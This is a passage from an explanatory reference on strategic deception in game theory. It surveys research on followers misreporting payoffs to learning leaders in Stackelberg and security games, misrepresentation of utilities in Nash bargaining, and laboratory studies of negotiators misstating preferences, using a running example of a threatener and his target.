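| **Counter-policy** | 0 | 1/2 | −1/200 | 1/4 − 1/400 |

She could also give up on learning and use the same patrol against everybody. Her best such patrol is (1/2, 1/2), which gives her an average of 0.

The ranger loses little by using the counter-policy because the two types differ over something that hardly matters to her. Type B is indifferent between the areas, so being sent to the second makes him no worse off, while an impostor minds a great deal.

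It also relies on the poacher continuing to imitate type B. Once the ranger has chosen a patrol close to (1/2, 1/2), a type-A poacher could stop imitating, raid area 1 and get nearly 1. The ranger would then know that he was not type B, because type B would have raided area 2. He could therefore expect to profit only until she changed the patrol. Gan and colleagues left for later research the case of a follower who switches back.

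### How much deception matters

A leader who ignores the possibility of deception can lose almost all of her payoff. In another of their examples, the leader and the follower each have two actions. The leader gets 1 if both choose their first action, a tiny amount ε if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. One type of follower always prefers his first action and the other type always prefers his second, but both types are much better off when the leader chooses her second.

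A trusting leader matches whichever action she expects. The follower who prefers his first action therefore pretends to prefer his second, which raises his utility from 0.2 to 0.8. The leader then gets ε from both types. If she had committed to her first action regardless, he would have had no reason to pretend, and she would have averaged 1/2 with the two types equally likely. When ε is 0.001, that is 500 times what she gets by trusting, and the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks.

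Finding the best policy is difficult, however. The leader can quickly compute her best commitment against one known type, even in large games. But when followers may lie, she has to choose her treatment of all the types together, since one type may imitate another to get its treatment. Gan and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

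Approximating the best policy is hardly easier than finding it. When there are n types, a crude method guarantees the leader at least 1/n of the best possible result. It finds the best policy for each type separately and keeps the most valuable one. No fast method can guarantee much more unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly.

If there are only a few types, a computer can get around this difficulty by working through the combinations. Alternatively, the ranger can choose at random among several treatments for each reported type, with the requirement that honesty be every type's best choice. The problem then becomes a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The extra randomness can also improve the ranger's results. In one example with three types of poacher, it raises her average payoff from at most 1/3 to 2/3.

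When Gan and colleagues generated games at random, even a leader who trusted deceitful followers usually did nearly as well as one who faced honest followers, though her losses grew with the number of types she had to tell apart. One reason the losses were usually small is that a follower's lie sometimes helps the leader. They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects. Both get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and leaves the other with −3. An honest follower always defects, so the leader defects too. If the follower persuades her that he values mutual cooperation at 1 instead of −1, she expects him to cooperate if she does. She commits to cooperating, he cooperates to keep up the pretence, and both get −1 instead of −2.

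### The best false payoffs

The size of that lie matters if the leader can randomise, as she can elsewhere in the paper. A follower who really valued mutual cooperation at 1 would cooperate even if the leader did so only half the time. If he claims that value, she will therefore cooperate half the time, which gives her −1/2 and him −2, no better than he got by being honest. He does better to claim a value of 0. A follower with that value would cooperate only if the leader was certain to, so she has to commit to always cooperating, and both get −1.

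Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, worked out how a follower can find the best lie in any game of this kind if he may claim any payoffs. By claiming false payoffs, he can bring about any combination of commitment and response, provided that it gives the leader at least her maximin value, which is the most she can guarantee herself whatever he does.

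He can't push her below her maximin value, because she could always commit to the strategy that guarantees it. But he can reach any outcome that gives her at least that much. Suppose he wants her to commit to x, to which he will respond with action j. He behaves as if he would respond to x with j and to any other commitment with whatever hurts her most. If x with j gives her at least her maximin value, no other commitment looks better to her. The follower's false values therefore contain a threat to punish her for choosing anything but x.

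This argument has a gap, because an arbitrary pattern of responses may not fit any utility function, and a leader who noticed this would know that the follower was lying. The paper mainly shows that a suitable set of false payoffs always exists. In outline, the follower claims to want the opposite of what the leader wants when he uses certain other actions. He sets the claimed payoffs for j so that j is his best response only where it gives the leader no more than she gets at x.

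The follower can find his best lie in three steps.

1. He computes the leader's maximin value.
2. For each of his own actions, he finds the commitment that would give him the most, by his true values, if he responded with that action. He considers only commitments that would give the leader at least her maximin value.
3. He picks the best of these results and constructs false payoffs that produce it.

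The first step requires solving one linear program, and the second requires one for each of the follower's actions. A follower with ten actions therefore solves eleven programs and then carries out the construction, which is also quick. The total time grows polynomially with the size of the game, whereas trying every possible set of false payoffs would never end, because there are infinitely many.

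In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader's maximin value is −2, which she guarantees by defecting. If the follower plans to defect, she can get −2 only by committing to certain defection, which also leaves him with −2. If he plans to cooperate, every commitment gives her at least −2, and the best one for him is certain cooperation, which gives him −1. So no lie could get him more than −1.

Birmpas and colleagues also give an example in which the follower's gain from lying can be arbitrarily large. The follower has a safe action that gives him α whatever the leader does. His other action gives him 1 if she chooses her second action and nothing if she chooses her first. The leader gets 1 only if she chooses her first action and he forgoes the safe one. If α is 0.1 and she knows it, she chooses her first action nine times in ten, which leaves him just willing to forgo the safe action, and he gets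 0.1. If he convinces her that the safe action is worth 0.99 to him, she chooses her first action only one time in a hundred, and he gets 0.99. Alice does much the same when she understates what she would lose by refusing Bob.

The follower should not claim a full 1 in this example, because the leader would then expect to gain nothing whatever she did, and would have no reason to choose the commitment he wanted. Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can avoid such ties by giving up an arbitrarily small part of his gain, except in games where the leader has two equally good actions against one of the follower's actions.

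### When the guard learns nothing

In security games, the attacker's best lie is usually one that leads the defender to play her maximin strategy, which protects her best against the most damaging response. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) proved that the attacker can always do as well as possible this way when the defender divides her guards among several targets and he chooses one of them. She could have computed her maximin strategy from her own payoffs before observing him, so she gains nothing by trying to learn about him.

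The result is stronger if her maximin strategy gives every target some protection but none full protection. Every best lie then leads her to play that strategy, and one of the best lies is that the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever is good for her is equally bad for him. An attacker can easily make this claim plausible, since people expect attackers to want to do damage.

In the paper's example, one guard protects two targets that matter equally to the defender. The attacker gets 3 from a successful attack on the first, 1 from a successful attack on the second and 0 if the guard stops him. If he is honest about these values, the defender guards the targets with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. He attacks the first and gets 3/4 on average, while she gets −1/4. If he pretends that the targets are worth the same to him, she guards each with probability 1/2. He still attacks the first, but now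 gets 3/2 on average, while she gets −1/2.

The ranger's case fits the pattern because type B's payoffs are almost exactly the negative of hers. Using the method of Birmpas and colleagues, we find that a type-A poacher free to claim any payoffs could get about 1.005, compared with the 1 he gets by imitating type B.

The defender can use the ranger's trick here too. If she hears that the targets are worth the same to the attacker, she guards the first with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 0.49. An attacker with those values would attack the second, so the impostor must attack it too, and he gets only about 1/2. She should make this adjustment only when she hears that suspicious claim. If she also lowered the second target's protection by 0.01 against an honest attacker, he would switch to that target, and she would get −0.76 instead of −0.25.

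An attacker who can claim any values may respond with a slightly different lie, for example that the first target is worth 1.1 to him. The defender therefore needs a rule that covers every claim. When the possible types form a finite list, Gan and colleagues can compute the best rule quickly, although the same problem is NP-hard in Stackelberg games generally. They compare what the defender gets under a rule with what she would have got from an honest attacker, and judge the rule by the worst case across types.

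When the range of attacker types is infinite or unknown, they suggest that the defender steer the attacker at random among the targets that his claimed values make equally attractive, favouring those where an attack hurts her less. An honest attacker is indifferent between these targets, but an impostor is not. In the example with two targets, this reduces the liar's payoff from 3/2 to 1, still more than the 3/4 he would get by being honest.

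In their simulations, a defender lost very little by ignoring deception when the lists of attacker types were randomly generated. She lost much more when the researchers added to each list a single type that made the game zero-sum, because every other type then had a type worth imitating. With the best rule, she sometimes recovered almost all of the loss.

### Imitation over many rounds

The follower in these models knows the leader's payoffs, which he needs to choose his lie. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) studies a follower who lacks this knowledge. He tries out different false values and sees what the leader commits to each time, as a customer might open several accounts with an online shop to see what prices it offers each one. The number of trials he needs to find the best lie grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The result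 depends on the leader taking each attempt for a different person, which is plausible for a website but much less so for a kidnapper dealing with one family.

Chen, Deng and Li (2022), in *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games*, showed that a follower can also compute his best lie quickly in games where the players move several times. Nguyen and Sinha (2022), in *The Art of Manipulation*, studied an attacker who spreads his misleading attacks over several periods while the defender keeps updating her patrols.

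A different kind of deceiver stops pretending once the other side has adapted. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, compare him to a pool shark, who plays badly until someone bets against him. In their model, the deceiver faces a simple learner who reacts only to how often the deceiver has taken each action. They define the deception bonus as how much more the deceiver earns from the best deceptive sequence of play than from the best strategy he could announce and stick to.

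In one of their games, the deceiver chooses between two actions, and the opponent wins 1 from him by guessing correctly and loses 1 to him by guessing wrongly. The opponent can also decline to guess and receive a tiny sure gain. If the deceiver announced the probability of each action, he could do no better than 0. Instead, he alternates between the actions. Whenever he has played one action more often than the other, the opponent guesses that action and the deceiver plays the other. When he has played both equally often, the opponent declines to guess, so the deceiver wins about every second round.

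Some games offer no such bonus, for instance those in which one action is best for the opponent whatever the deceiver does. Where there is a bonus, the best sequence of actions may be hard to find. Against an opponent who always picks the action that would have done best so far, even approximating the best payoff is NP-hard. However, a follower who keeps up a single false identity can quickly find the best one to use.

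Leaders can exploit learners too. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the follower learns by trial which of his actions gives him the best results. The leader first rewards one action until its average result looks good, then changes her behaviour so that the action serves her and is no longer best for him. The paper proves that the leader benefits from this in a certain class of games, not in all games. An extortionist who kept his word after small early payments in order to collect a larger one later would be using a similar method.

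### Bob punishes claims of low harm

Bob can try something like the ranger's counter-policy on Alice, for whom the harm is 100 with probability p and 20 otherwise. The derivation that follows is original to this reference. Bob asks Alice which type she is, and commits to treating people who claim low harm worse than the claim alone would justify. He takes a payment from them and then, with probability k, carries out the threat anyway. As before, he harms anyone who refuses to pay, and carrying out the threat costs him 10.

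An honest low type loses 20 if she refuses. If she accepts, she loses her payment plus an average of 20k from the harm, so the most she will pay is 20 − 20k.

A high type who makes the same claim pays 20 − 20k and loses an average of 100k from the harm, for a total of 20 + 80k. So Bob can charge people who admit to high harm 20 + 80k and not harm them. At that price a high type does no better by lying, and we assume that she then tells the truth.

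Bob receives 20 + 80k from high types. From low types he receives 20 − 20k and bears an average execution cost of 10k, which leaves him 20 − 30k. His average takings are

p(20 + 80k) + (1 − p)(20 − 30k) = 20 + k(110p − 30).

| | k = 0 | k = 1/2 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low type pays** | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| **High type pays** | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| **Bob's average if p = 0.1** | 20 | 10.5 | 1 |
| **Bob's average if p = 0.5** | 20 | 32.5 | 45 |

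If p is above 3/11, Bob's takings rise with k, so he should set k to 1. He then harms everyone who claims low harm and charges everyone else 100, which is the same as demanding 100 from the start. If p is below 3/11, he should set k to 0, which is the same as demanding 20. No value in between beats the better of these two, so the counter-policy gains Bob nothing he couldn't get from a single demand.

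The ranger did much better because the two types of poacher wanted different things, and she could deter an impostor by moving the honest type B to an area he liked just as well. Alice's two types both want to pay less and suffer less harm, and differ only in how much they mind the harm, so Bob can make the low type's treatment unattractive to a high type only by adding harm to it. For each unit of k, he forgoes 20 in payment from every low type and spends 10 on execution.

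Since high types tell the truth under this policy, everyone who claims low harm is honest. Bob deters false claims of indifference only by harming people who really are close to indifferent, and he knows this when he does it. He would rather take their money and save himself the 10, but if Alice expected him to relent, a high type would claim low harm and pay the smaller sum. He needs a commitment to harm people who have paid him and told him the truth. (The low type is no worse off overall, because the lower payment makes up for the harm. She loses 20 whatever k is.)

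Bob's problem closely resembles that of a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer will pay. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the No Learning Theorem. If a seller deals repeatedly with a patient buyer whose valuation stays the same, no scheme for adjusting prices to his past purchases earns more than charging the best single price every time. The buyer foresees that buying at a high price will lead the seller to charge him more later, so he holds back. If Bob threatened a patient Alice every month, the same reasoning suggests that he could not profit from what he learned from her earlier payments.

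The theorem assumes that the seller can commit to a plan. A seller who can't may do worse, because buyers expect him to use whatever they reveal against them. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the case of workers who hold back output because they fear the firm will raise next year's target. Alice has the same reason not to pay 100 the first time Bob asks.

But Albert and colleagues found that pricing is an exception. They proved that, in repeated Stackelberg games with randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that a leader can profit from learning approaches one as the number of follower types grows, even if the follower is fully strategic. The ranger's prospects are therefore better than Bob's. A threatener could do better by choosing among several things to threaten, if different types of target would least like to lose different things.

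Bob is more willing to execute if the low type is completely indifferent. When the low harm is 0 instead of 20, he forgoes no payment from low types and bears only the execution cost, so his average takings become k(110p − 10). He then harms everyone who claims indifference whenever p is above 1/11. A high type who pretends to be indifferent therefore gains only if Bob believes that fewer than one target in eleven cares. If she instead claims a harm of 20 where that is the low value, she gains as long as he believes that fewer than three in eleven have the higher value.

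## Bargainers who report false utility functions

So far, Bob has dictated terms that Alice could only accept or reject. Often neither side can dictate terms and they have to bargain, as the ransomware gangs did with many of their victims. The deal they reach depends on how badly each would do without one, and both have a reason to lie about that.

### The Nash solution

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, surveys the theory of such bargains, which the mathematician John Nash founded in 1950. A bargaining problem consists of the payoffs the two sides could reach by agreement and the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises

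(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two sides' utilities from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities from disagreement.

Nash proved that his bargaining solution is the only rule with four properties. No other agreement would make one side better off without hurting the other. If the problem is symmetric, so is the solution. Multiplying one side's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the agreement, because the new numbers describe the same preferences. And if some agreements become unavailable but the solution is still available, it remains the solution.

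The formula also describes the result of some kinds of haggling, even though hagglers don't multiply utilities. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two players take turns making offers until one accepts. As the players become more patient, the result approaches the Nash solution. An arbitrator could also apply the formula directly to the utility functions the two sides report.

A threatener who commits to harming the other side if talks fail worsens her disagreement point, which shifts the agreement in his favour. Nash's 1953 model includes the choice of threats. As *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes it, each player chooses what to do if talks fail, and both then receive the Nash solution calculated from those choices. Neither player carries out their threat, but the threats affect how much each gets.

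### Two divisions

Suppose that Alice and Bob are dividing one unit of a good and get nothing if they fail to agree. Bob's utility is linear, meaning that it equals his share. Alice's utility from a share x is √x, so a quarter of the good is worth 1/2 to her and the other three quarters add only another 1/2. She would accept a sure quarter in exchange for an even chance of the whole. Economists call such an agent risk-averse and her utility function concave. The Nash solution maximises

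√x × (1 − x),

which happens when 1 − x = 2x, so Alice gets 1/3. She gets less than Bob because she is less willing to risk a failure of the talks.

If Alice claims that her utility is linear too, the rule maximises x(1 − x) and gives her 1/2. Her true utility rises from 0.58 to 0.71. The same lie works under the best-known alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could hope for. Under that rule, Alice would get 0.38 if she were honest and 1/2 if she claimed that her utility was linear.

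Now suppose that they are dividing 100 in money, that both have linear utility, and that money is worth the same to each of them. Economists call this transferable utility. If talks fail, Bob will do Alice harm worth 40 to her, at no cost to himself, so the disagreement point is (−40, 0). If Alice gets x, the product of the gains is

(x + 40)(100 − x),

which is largest when x is 30. If she convinces Bob that the harm would mean nothing to her, the disagreement point becomes (0, 0) and she gets 50. In general, if the disagreement payoffs are a for Alice and b for Bob, she gets (100 + a − b)/2. Each unit of harm that Bob believes in costs her half a unit.

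The formula also shows when a threat is worth making. If carrying it out would cost Bob 10, b is −10 and Alice gets 35. He still gains from the threat, but only because it would hurt her more than him. If she convinced him that the harm to her was less than 10, he would do better not to make the threat. When Bob could name a price, his safe demand of 20 worked whatever the execution cost, but when he has to bargain, that cost weakens his position.

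Alice gains nothing by claiming that everything, money included, matters half as much to her as it does, because the Nash solution does not depend on the scale of her utilities. To gain from lying, she has to understate how much the harm matters to her relative to money.

Real bargainers may respond less to a threat than the formula implies. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, found that experimental subjects responded too little to differences in what each side would get if talks failed. If Bob would have settled for something close to an equal split anyway, Alice saves less than 20 by hiding the harm.

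### When both sides lie

Economists model such lies as a distortion game. Each side reports a utility function, the bargaining rule produces an agreement from the reports, and each side values that agreement by its true utility function. In the first example, Alice's share depends on the reports as follows.

| | Bob claims linear utility | Bob claims square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice claims linear utility** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
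| **Alice claims square-root utility** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Alice and Bob each get more by claiming linear utility, whatever the other claims, so claiming it is a dominant strategy.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that when two bargainers divide a single good under the Nash solution, each does best to report the least concave utility function allowed. They assumed that each side knows how the other ranks the sure outcomes, which is reasonable because both want more of the good. A bargainer can then lie only about his attitude to risk. They also allowed only concave reports, so nobody could claim to enjoy risk. The least concave function allowed is therefore linear, and when both sides report it, they divide the good equally. Kannai (1977), in *Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions*, has the corresponding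 result for several goods, where each side reports the least concave function that fits its known ranking of the outcomes.

If the rankings are also private, bargainers can lie about which goods they prefer, and no report is best in every case. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied this game for a class of rules that includes those of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky, still allowing only concave, increasing reports. In a Nash equilibrium of the game, neither side gains by changing its report alone. Sobel showed that such equilibria can produce any allocation that would result if both sides had equal incomes and bought the goods at market prices according to their true utilities. The division can therefore be reasonable even when both sides lie. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extended the result to trade among any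 number of people.

The lies can cancel out because both sides exaggerate in the same direction, towards linear utility, and neither can go past it. Suppose Alice and Bob both have square-root utility. They divide the good equally whether both are honest or both claim to be linear, but if only Bob can lie, he gets 2/3. When one side is more risk-averse than the other, the lies don't cancel exactly. In the earlier example where Bob really is linear, he has nothing to exaggerate and loses 1/6 of the good to Alice's lie.

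Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, questioned the assumption that bargainers report only concave utility functions. An arbitrator might accept only concave reports, but without an arbitrator, a bargainer who is willing to lie has no reason to submit one. In Gómez's version, a bargainer may claim to enjoy risk. If, according to their reports, there is no compromise that both bargainers would prefer to a gamble, a coin toss decides who gets everything.

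This change produces many equilibria, and any division that both sides like at least as much as the coin toss can result from one of them. In our first example, Alice values the coin toss at 1/2, the same as a quarter of the good, and Bob will not take less than half the good, so Alice's share can be anything from 1/4 to 1/2. Her best possible result is equal division, which is the only result when reports must be concave.

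It now matters who reports first. Suppose Bob commits to claiming that a share y is worth 1 − √(1 − y) to him. Three quarters of the good would then be worth only 1/2 to him, so he appears to care mostly about the last part of it. If Alice is honest, the Nash solution gives him 3/4. She can't improve on her quarter, because a more aggressive report would lead to the coin toss, which she likes no better. Gómez observes that such a report works as a threat to disagree unless the person making it gets a certain amount.

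### Claims about the disagreement payoff

When Alice lies about Bob's threat, she misreports her disagreement payoff, so the result depends on how far she can exaggerate it. Suppose that neither side can claim to do better when talks fail and Bob carries out his threat than if he had made no threat. The highest disagreement payoff that either can claim is then 0, so both claim it and get 50. If carrying out the threat would harm Alice by 40 and Bob by 10, she would get only 35 if both were honest. She does better when both lie because she has more harm to hide than he does.

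But people can also claim to have an attractive alternative, such as another buyer. If Alice could persuade Bob that disagreement was worth 40 to her, she would get 70. Bob can make the same kind of claim, and each of them gains half a unit for every unit added to his or her own claim until the two claims add up to 100. Beyond that, no split would give both of them at least what they claim to get from disagreement. If Alice claims a and Bob claims 100 − a, the formula gives her a.

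Any division that both prefer to true disagreement can therefore be an equilibrium, including one in which Alice gets nothing and pays Bob nearly 40. The claims now function simply as demands. Kıbrıs's survey describes a demand game that Nash also proposed in 1953, in which incompatible demands lead to disagreement with some probability and otherwise both players get what they asked for. As that probability approaches 1, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution for the true payoffs, which in Alice's case is 30. If Bob knows what Alice stands to lose, a bold claim doesn't help her much, because he also knows that she is more afraid than he is of demanding too much.

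If the other bargainer doesn't know how weak Alice's position is, her weakness may not reduce her payoff at all. In *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, van Damme and Lang (2022) studied bargains in which each side keeps its disagreement payoff secret but both know that agreement would be better. They proved that when the two disagreement payoffs are statistically independent, no procedure can always reach an efficient agreement and also give a bargainer more when her disagreement payoff is higher. The same holds when the payoffs are correlated, as long as utility is transferable, as in our example, and every combination of payoffs is possible.

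The reason is easiest to see in the independent case. If the procedure always ends in agreement, nobody receives the disagreement payoff, so that payoff doesn't affect how much Alice values what she gets. If those who claimed to fear disagreement less got better terms, everybody would make that claim. A procedure that nobody can gain by deceiving must therefore give every type of Alice the same payoff on average.

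Bob could make Alice pay more when she had more to lose, but only if talks sometimes failed. Similarly, he earlier had to punish claims of low harm. Van Damme and Lang doubt that bargainers would keep to such a procedure, because both would want to renegotiate after a failure.

### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong set out a more pessimistic view in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. One of them, *In the Pareto world, liars prosper*, shows that under any bargaining rule that is efficient and treats the two sides alike in a symmetric problem, at least one side can sometimes gain by lying.

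In his example, X and Y choose among options whose utilities for them are (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95) and (1, 0), or a lottery over these. Two inferior options, (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55), matter only later. If both are honest, the rule has to choose (0.95, 0.95). Now Y claims that this option is worth only 0.4 to him. If the rule responds with a lottery between (0, 1) and (0.95, 0.95), Y gains, because the lottery is truly worth more than 0.95 to him. To give him no gain, the rule has to choose (0.95, 0.95) for certain or a lottery between it and (1, 0).

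But suppose the true options had been (0, 1), (0.55, 0.55), (1, 0), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), from which the rule must choose (0.55, 0.55). X can claim that the option she values at 0.4 is worth 0.6 to her and that the one she values at 0.6 is worth 0.95. The reported options are now the same as after Y's lie, so the rule has to treat them the same way. If it prevents Y from gaining, X gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55, so no rule of this kind can prevent both lies.

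The gains in such an example may be tiny. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash solution would raise Y's utility only from 0.95 to about 0.958. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, went on to argue that a liar can gain far more than this. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, he wrote, a liar who knows everyone's preferences can obtain any single option that the other side prefers to disagreement. He claims that every other such option is worse for him than disagreement, which leaves the rule only one option to choose. (The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also takes account of each side's best possible result, so he has to adjust a few more of his claims.)

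*Lying in negotiations: a maximally bad problem*, a later post in the series, generalises the argument to all bargaining rules that depend only on the disagreement point and the two utility functions. An outcome is "admissible" if the honest side could reach it with some possible partner. A liar can get that outcome by claiming to have that partner's utility function, because the rule uses the reported functions and so produces the same result. The liar has to leave the other side only slightly more than it would get from disagreement, while the lying follower that Birmpas and colleagues studied had to leave the leader her maximin value.

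Suppose Bob wants 0.99 of the good in the first example. He claims that any smaller share would be worse for him than no deal, and if Alice reports honestly, she gets 0.01. In Gómez's version, Bob couldn't push her below a quarter, because every report had to treat a small share as better than nothing. Alice loses that protection when Bob can claim to prefer no deal. Alice could likewise claim that she would rather suffer the harm Bob threatens than hand over more than a penny.

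The argument applies to every rule partly because of how it defines "admissible". The liar chooses freely from a set of outcomes, but the set may be small, or may contain nothing better for him than what he would get by being honest. Armstrong's example is a random dictator, where a coin toss decides which side chooses the outcome. A liar who wins the toss can't do better than to choose his true favourite. But the rule is wasteful. If the winner takes the whole good, Alice's average utility is 1/2, compared with 0.71 from equal division, while Bob's is 1/2 either way.

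Some narrower problems have rules that liars can't exploit besides variants of the random dictator, which Armstrong suggests may be the only such rules. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (2023) describes a rule for sharing out divisible goods under which nobody gains by lying. It guarantees at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the maximum Nash welfare, a measure based on the product of everyone's utilities. To remove the incentive to lie, however, the rule leaves some of the goods unallocated.

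The term "maximally vulnerable" is also a poor guide to how much a liar gains. If two honest bargainers can use lotteries, the Nash solution gives each at least half of the largest gain over disagreement that he could have hoped for, so lying can at most double his gain. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) proves the same limit for groups of voters who divide a budget among projects by maximising the product of their utilities. In the paper's simulations, somebody could gain by lying in almost every case, but never by much. In a two-sided bargain, however, a liar who doubles his own gain may leave the honest side with almost nothing.

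### When the argument fails

Armstrong's liar succeeds only if he knows what the other side wants and which options are available, and if the other side is honest and believes him. If Bob only guesses at Alice's preferences, he may claim that he will accept only an option she likes less than disagreement, and then they reach no deal. Armstrong therefore suggests that bargainers hide their own utility functions. Dealing with many people at once also makes lying harder, because the liar then needs one false utility function that works against all of them.

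If both sides lie in this way, they usually fail to agree, unless one option is better for both than all the others. Suppose Alice and Bob each insist on 99 of the 100. They reach no deal, so Bob has to carry out his threat and Alice suffers the full 40 of harm. They would have made a deal if either had been honest, and two bargainers limited to concave reports would have split the 100 evenly.

The argument weakens as checking reveals more. Armstrong mentions inspecting the other side's history and reactions, or its code if it is a program, and refusing to deal with anyone who is hard to read. If Bob could establish Alice's utility function exactly, she could not get away with misreporting it. More often he might learn only that the harm to her was at least 30. She would then claim 30 and get 35, which is 5 more than if she were honest and 15 less than if he had learned nothing.

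## Negotiators who misstate their preferences in the laboratory

In bargaining experiments, some people tell the truth about their preferences even when a lie would earn them more, although bargaining theory assumes that people will report whatever false values benefit them most. Others mislead by keeping quiet. How often negotiators lie depends on what they want and whom they are bargaining with.

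### A feigned conflict

Two negotiators sometimes want the same thing without knowing it. An employer and a recruit might both prefer that she start work in June rather than September. Psychologists call this a common-value issue. If the recruit realizes this first, she can claim to prefer September, then pretend to give way and ask for more pay in return.

Suppose a June start is worth 20 points to each of two negotiators and a September start is worth nothing. They also have 100 points of pay to divide, and they want equal totals. If both are honest, they agree on June, split the pay evenly and get 70 points each. If one claims that June is worth minus 10 to her, she appears to need 65 points of the pay to match the other's total, and her true total is 85. But if she claims that June is worth minus 30, September appears better for the two of them combined, and the other negotiator may agree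 to September, which she doesn't actually want.

O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, put a common-value issue into a simulated negotiation and found that participants misrepresented it in 28% of their negotiations. Some stated a false preference, while others concealed their real one when the other side offered what they wanted. The target of a threat can also conceal a preference. If Bob threatens Alice's boat because he wrongly thinks it is what she cares about, she only has to keep quiet about her violin.

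Negotiators who cared mainly about their own results used the strategy more often, and negotiators used it less often when both sides had realised that they agreed. Those who used it did well. But negotiators' aspirations predicted these results better than their accuracy in reading the other side did, and ambitious people might have done well without lying.

Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016), in *The Misrepresentation Game*, looked for the best lie of this general kind. In their example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. Each fruit is worth $5 to him. Each apple is worth $10 to her, and oranges are worth nothing to her. If both are honest, a fair division gives her two apples and him everything else, so each gets $20. But if she claims to like all the fruit equally, he will think it fair if she takes the apples and he takes the oranges. She then gets $30 and he gets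 $15.

She has copied his preferences, which makes their interests look completely opposed. Gratch and his co-authors call this the fixed-pie lie, because negotiators already tend to assume that one side can gain only what the other loses. They report a proof that it is the best lie when each side simply ranks the issues, all the issues can be divided in the same way, and the liar knows the other side's ranking. An attacker's best lie to a guard was often similarly to claim that whatever was good for her was bad for him.

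A liar must first find out what the other negotiator wants. Gratch and colleagues suggest that she ask about two items at a time and claim to agree with each answer. If she lies too early, saying that she likes apples best, and then learns that he likes them least, she has to take apples she doesn't want or admit that she lied. In their simulations, an honest negotiator sometimes did better than a liar who had asked only some of the questions. Information about an opponent's motives also helped in the *Knowing Me, Knowing You* experiment, where self-interested negotiators who had it earned more than cooperative opponents who did not.

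Gratch and colleagues then tested whether the lie would deceive people. They asked 75 people, recruited online, to imagine dividing a basket of fruit with a partner and to read a dialogue between the two of them. The partner made everyone the same offer, but she told some readers the fixed-pie lie, told others her true preferences, and said nothing about them to the rest.

| | Partner lied | Partner was honest | Partner revealed nothing |
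|---|---|---|---|
| **Readers who accepted** | 88% | 58% | 56% |
| **Fairness of the offer (out of 5)** | 3.73 | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| **Trust in the partner (out of 5)** | 3.15 | 3.04 | 3.19 |

Readers preferred the liar's offer and trusted her no less than the others. The comparison slightly favours the liar, because the honest partner was greedy too. She let readers see that both sides could do better, but kept most of the benefit for herself. The experiment doesn't show how readers would have judged an honest partner with a fairer offer.

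### Misleading a competitive opponent

Steinel and De Dreu (2004), in *Social motives and strategic misrepresentation in social decision making*, gave participants information about payoffs. Participants could inform another person accurately, misinform them or withhold the information, and that person's decision would affect them both. The following payoffs illustrate the task but come from a similar experiment by Koning (2011), in *An instrumental approach to deception in bargaining*.

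| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participant's points** | 550 | 250 | 400 |
| **Decision maker's points** | 250 | 550 | 400 |

A competitive decision maker, who wants to finish as far ahead as possible, will choose option 2 if he knows the true figures. A cooperative one will choose option 3. Suppose the participant swaps the figures for the first two options. The competitive decision maker then chooses option 1, expecting to win by 300 points, and loses by 300. The cooperative one still chooses option 3, so this lie gains the participant nothing.

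Participants in Steinel and De Dreu's experiments misrepresented information in ways that could trick a competitive person into hurting himself and helping them. The target of a threat would like to do the same to the threatener, who also chooses what to do based on what he thinks will hurt the target.

Participants gave competitive decision makers less accurate and more false information than they gave cooperative ones. The difference was greatest among prosocial participants, who prefer equal outcomes and a high combined total for both sides. Being considerate in general evidently doesn't stop people from deceiving someone they expect to exploit them.

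In one of the four experiments, participants withheld the truth both out of greed and because they feared that the decision maker would exploit it, but they told falsehoods out of greed. This may matter for threats, because a target who hides what she values from an extortionist is presumably afraid, and fear in this experiment led people to withhold the truth rather than tell falsehoods.

In Koning's version, participants could change only the decision maker's payoffs, in steps of 50 points. Koning first sorted 78 students by how they divided points in nine hypothetical choices, such as one between 500 points each and 560 for themselves with 300 for the other person. Then 27 of the 32 selfish students and 34 of the 46 prosocial ones sent false figures, 61 (78%) in all. Adding the average changes to the true figures gives the payoffs the deceivers wanted the decision maker to expect.

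| Decision maker's points | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
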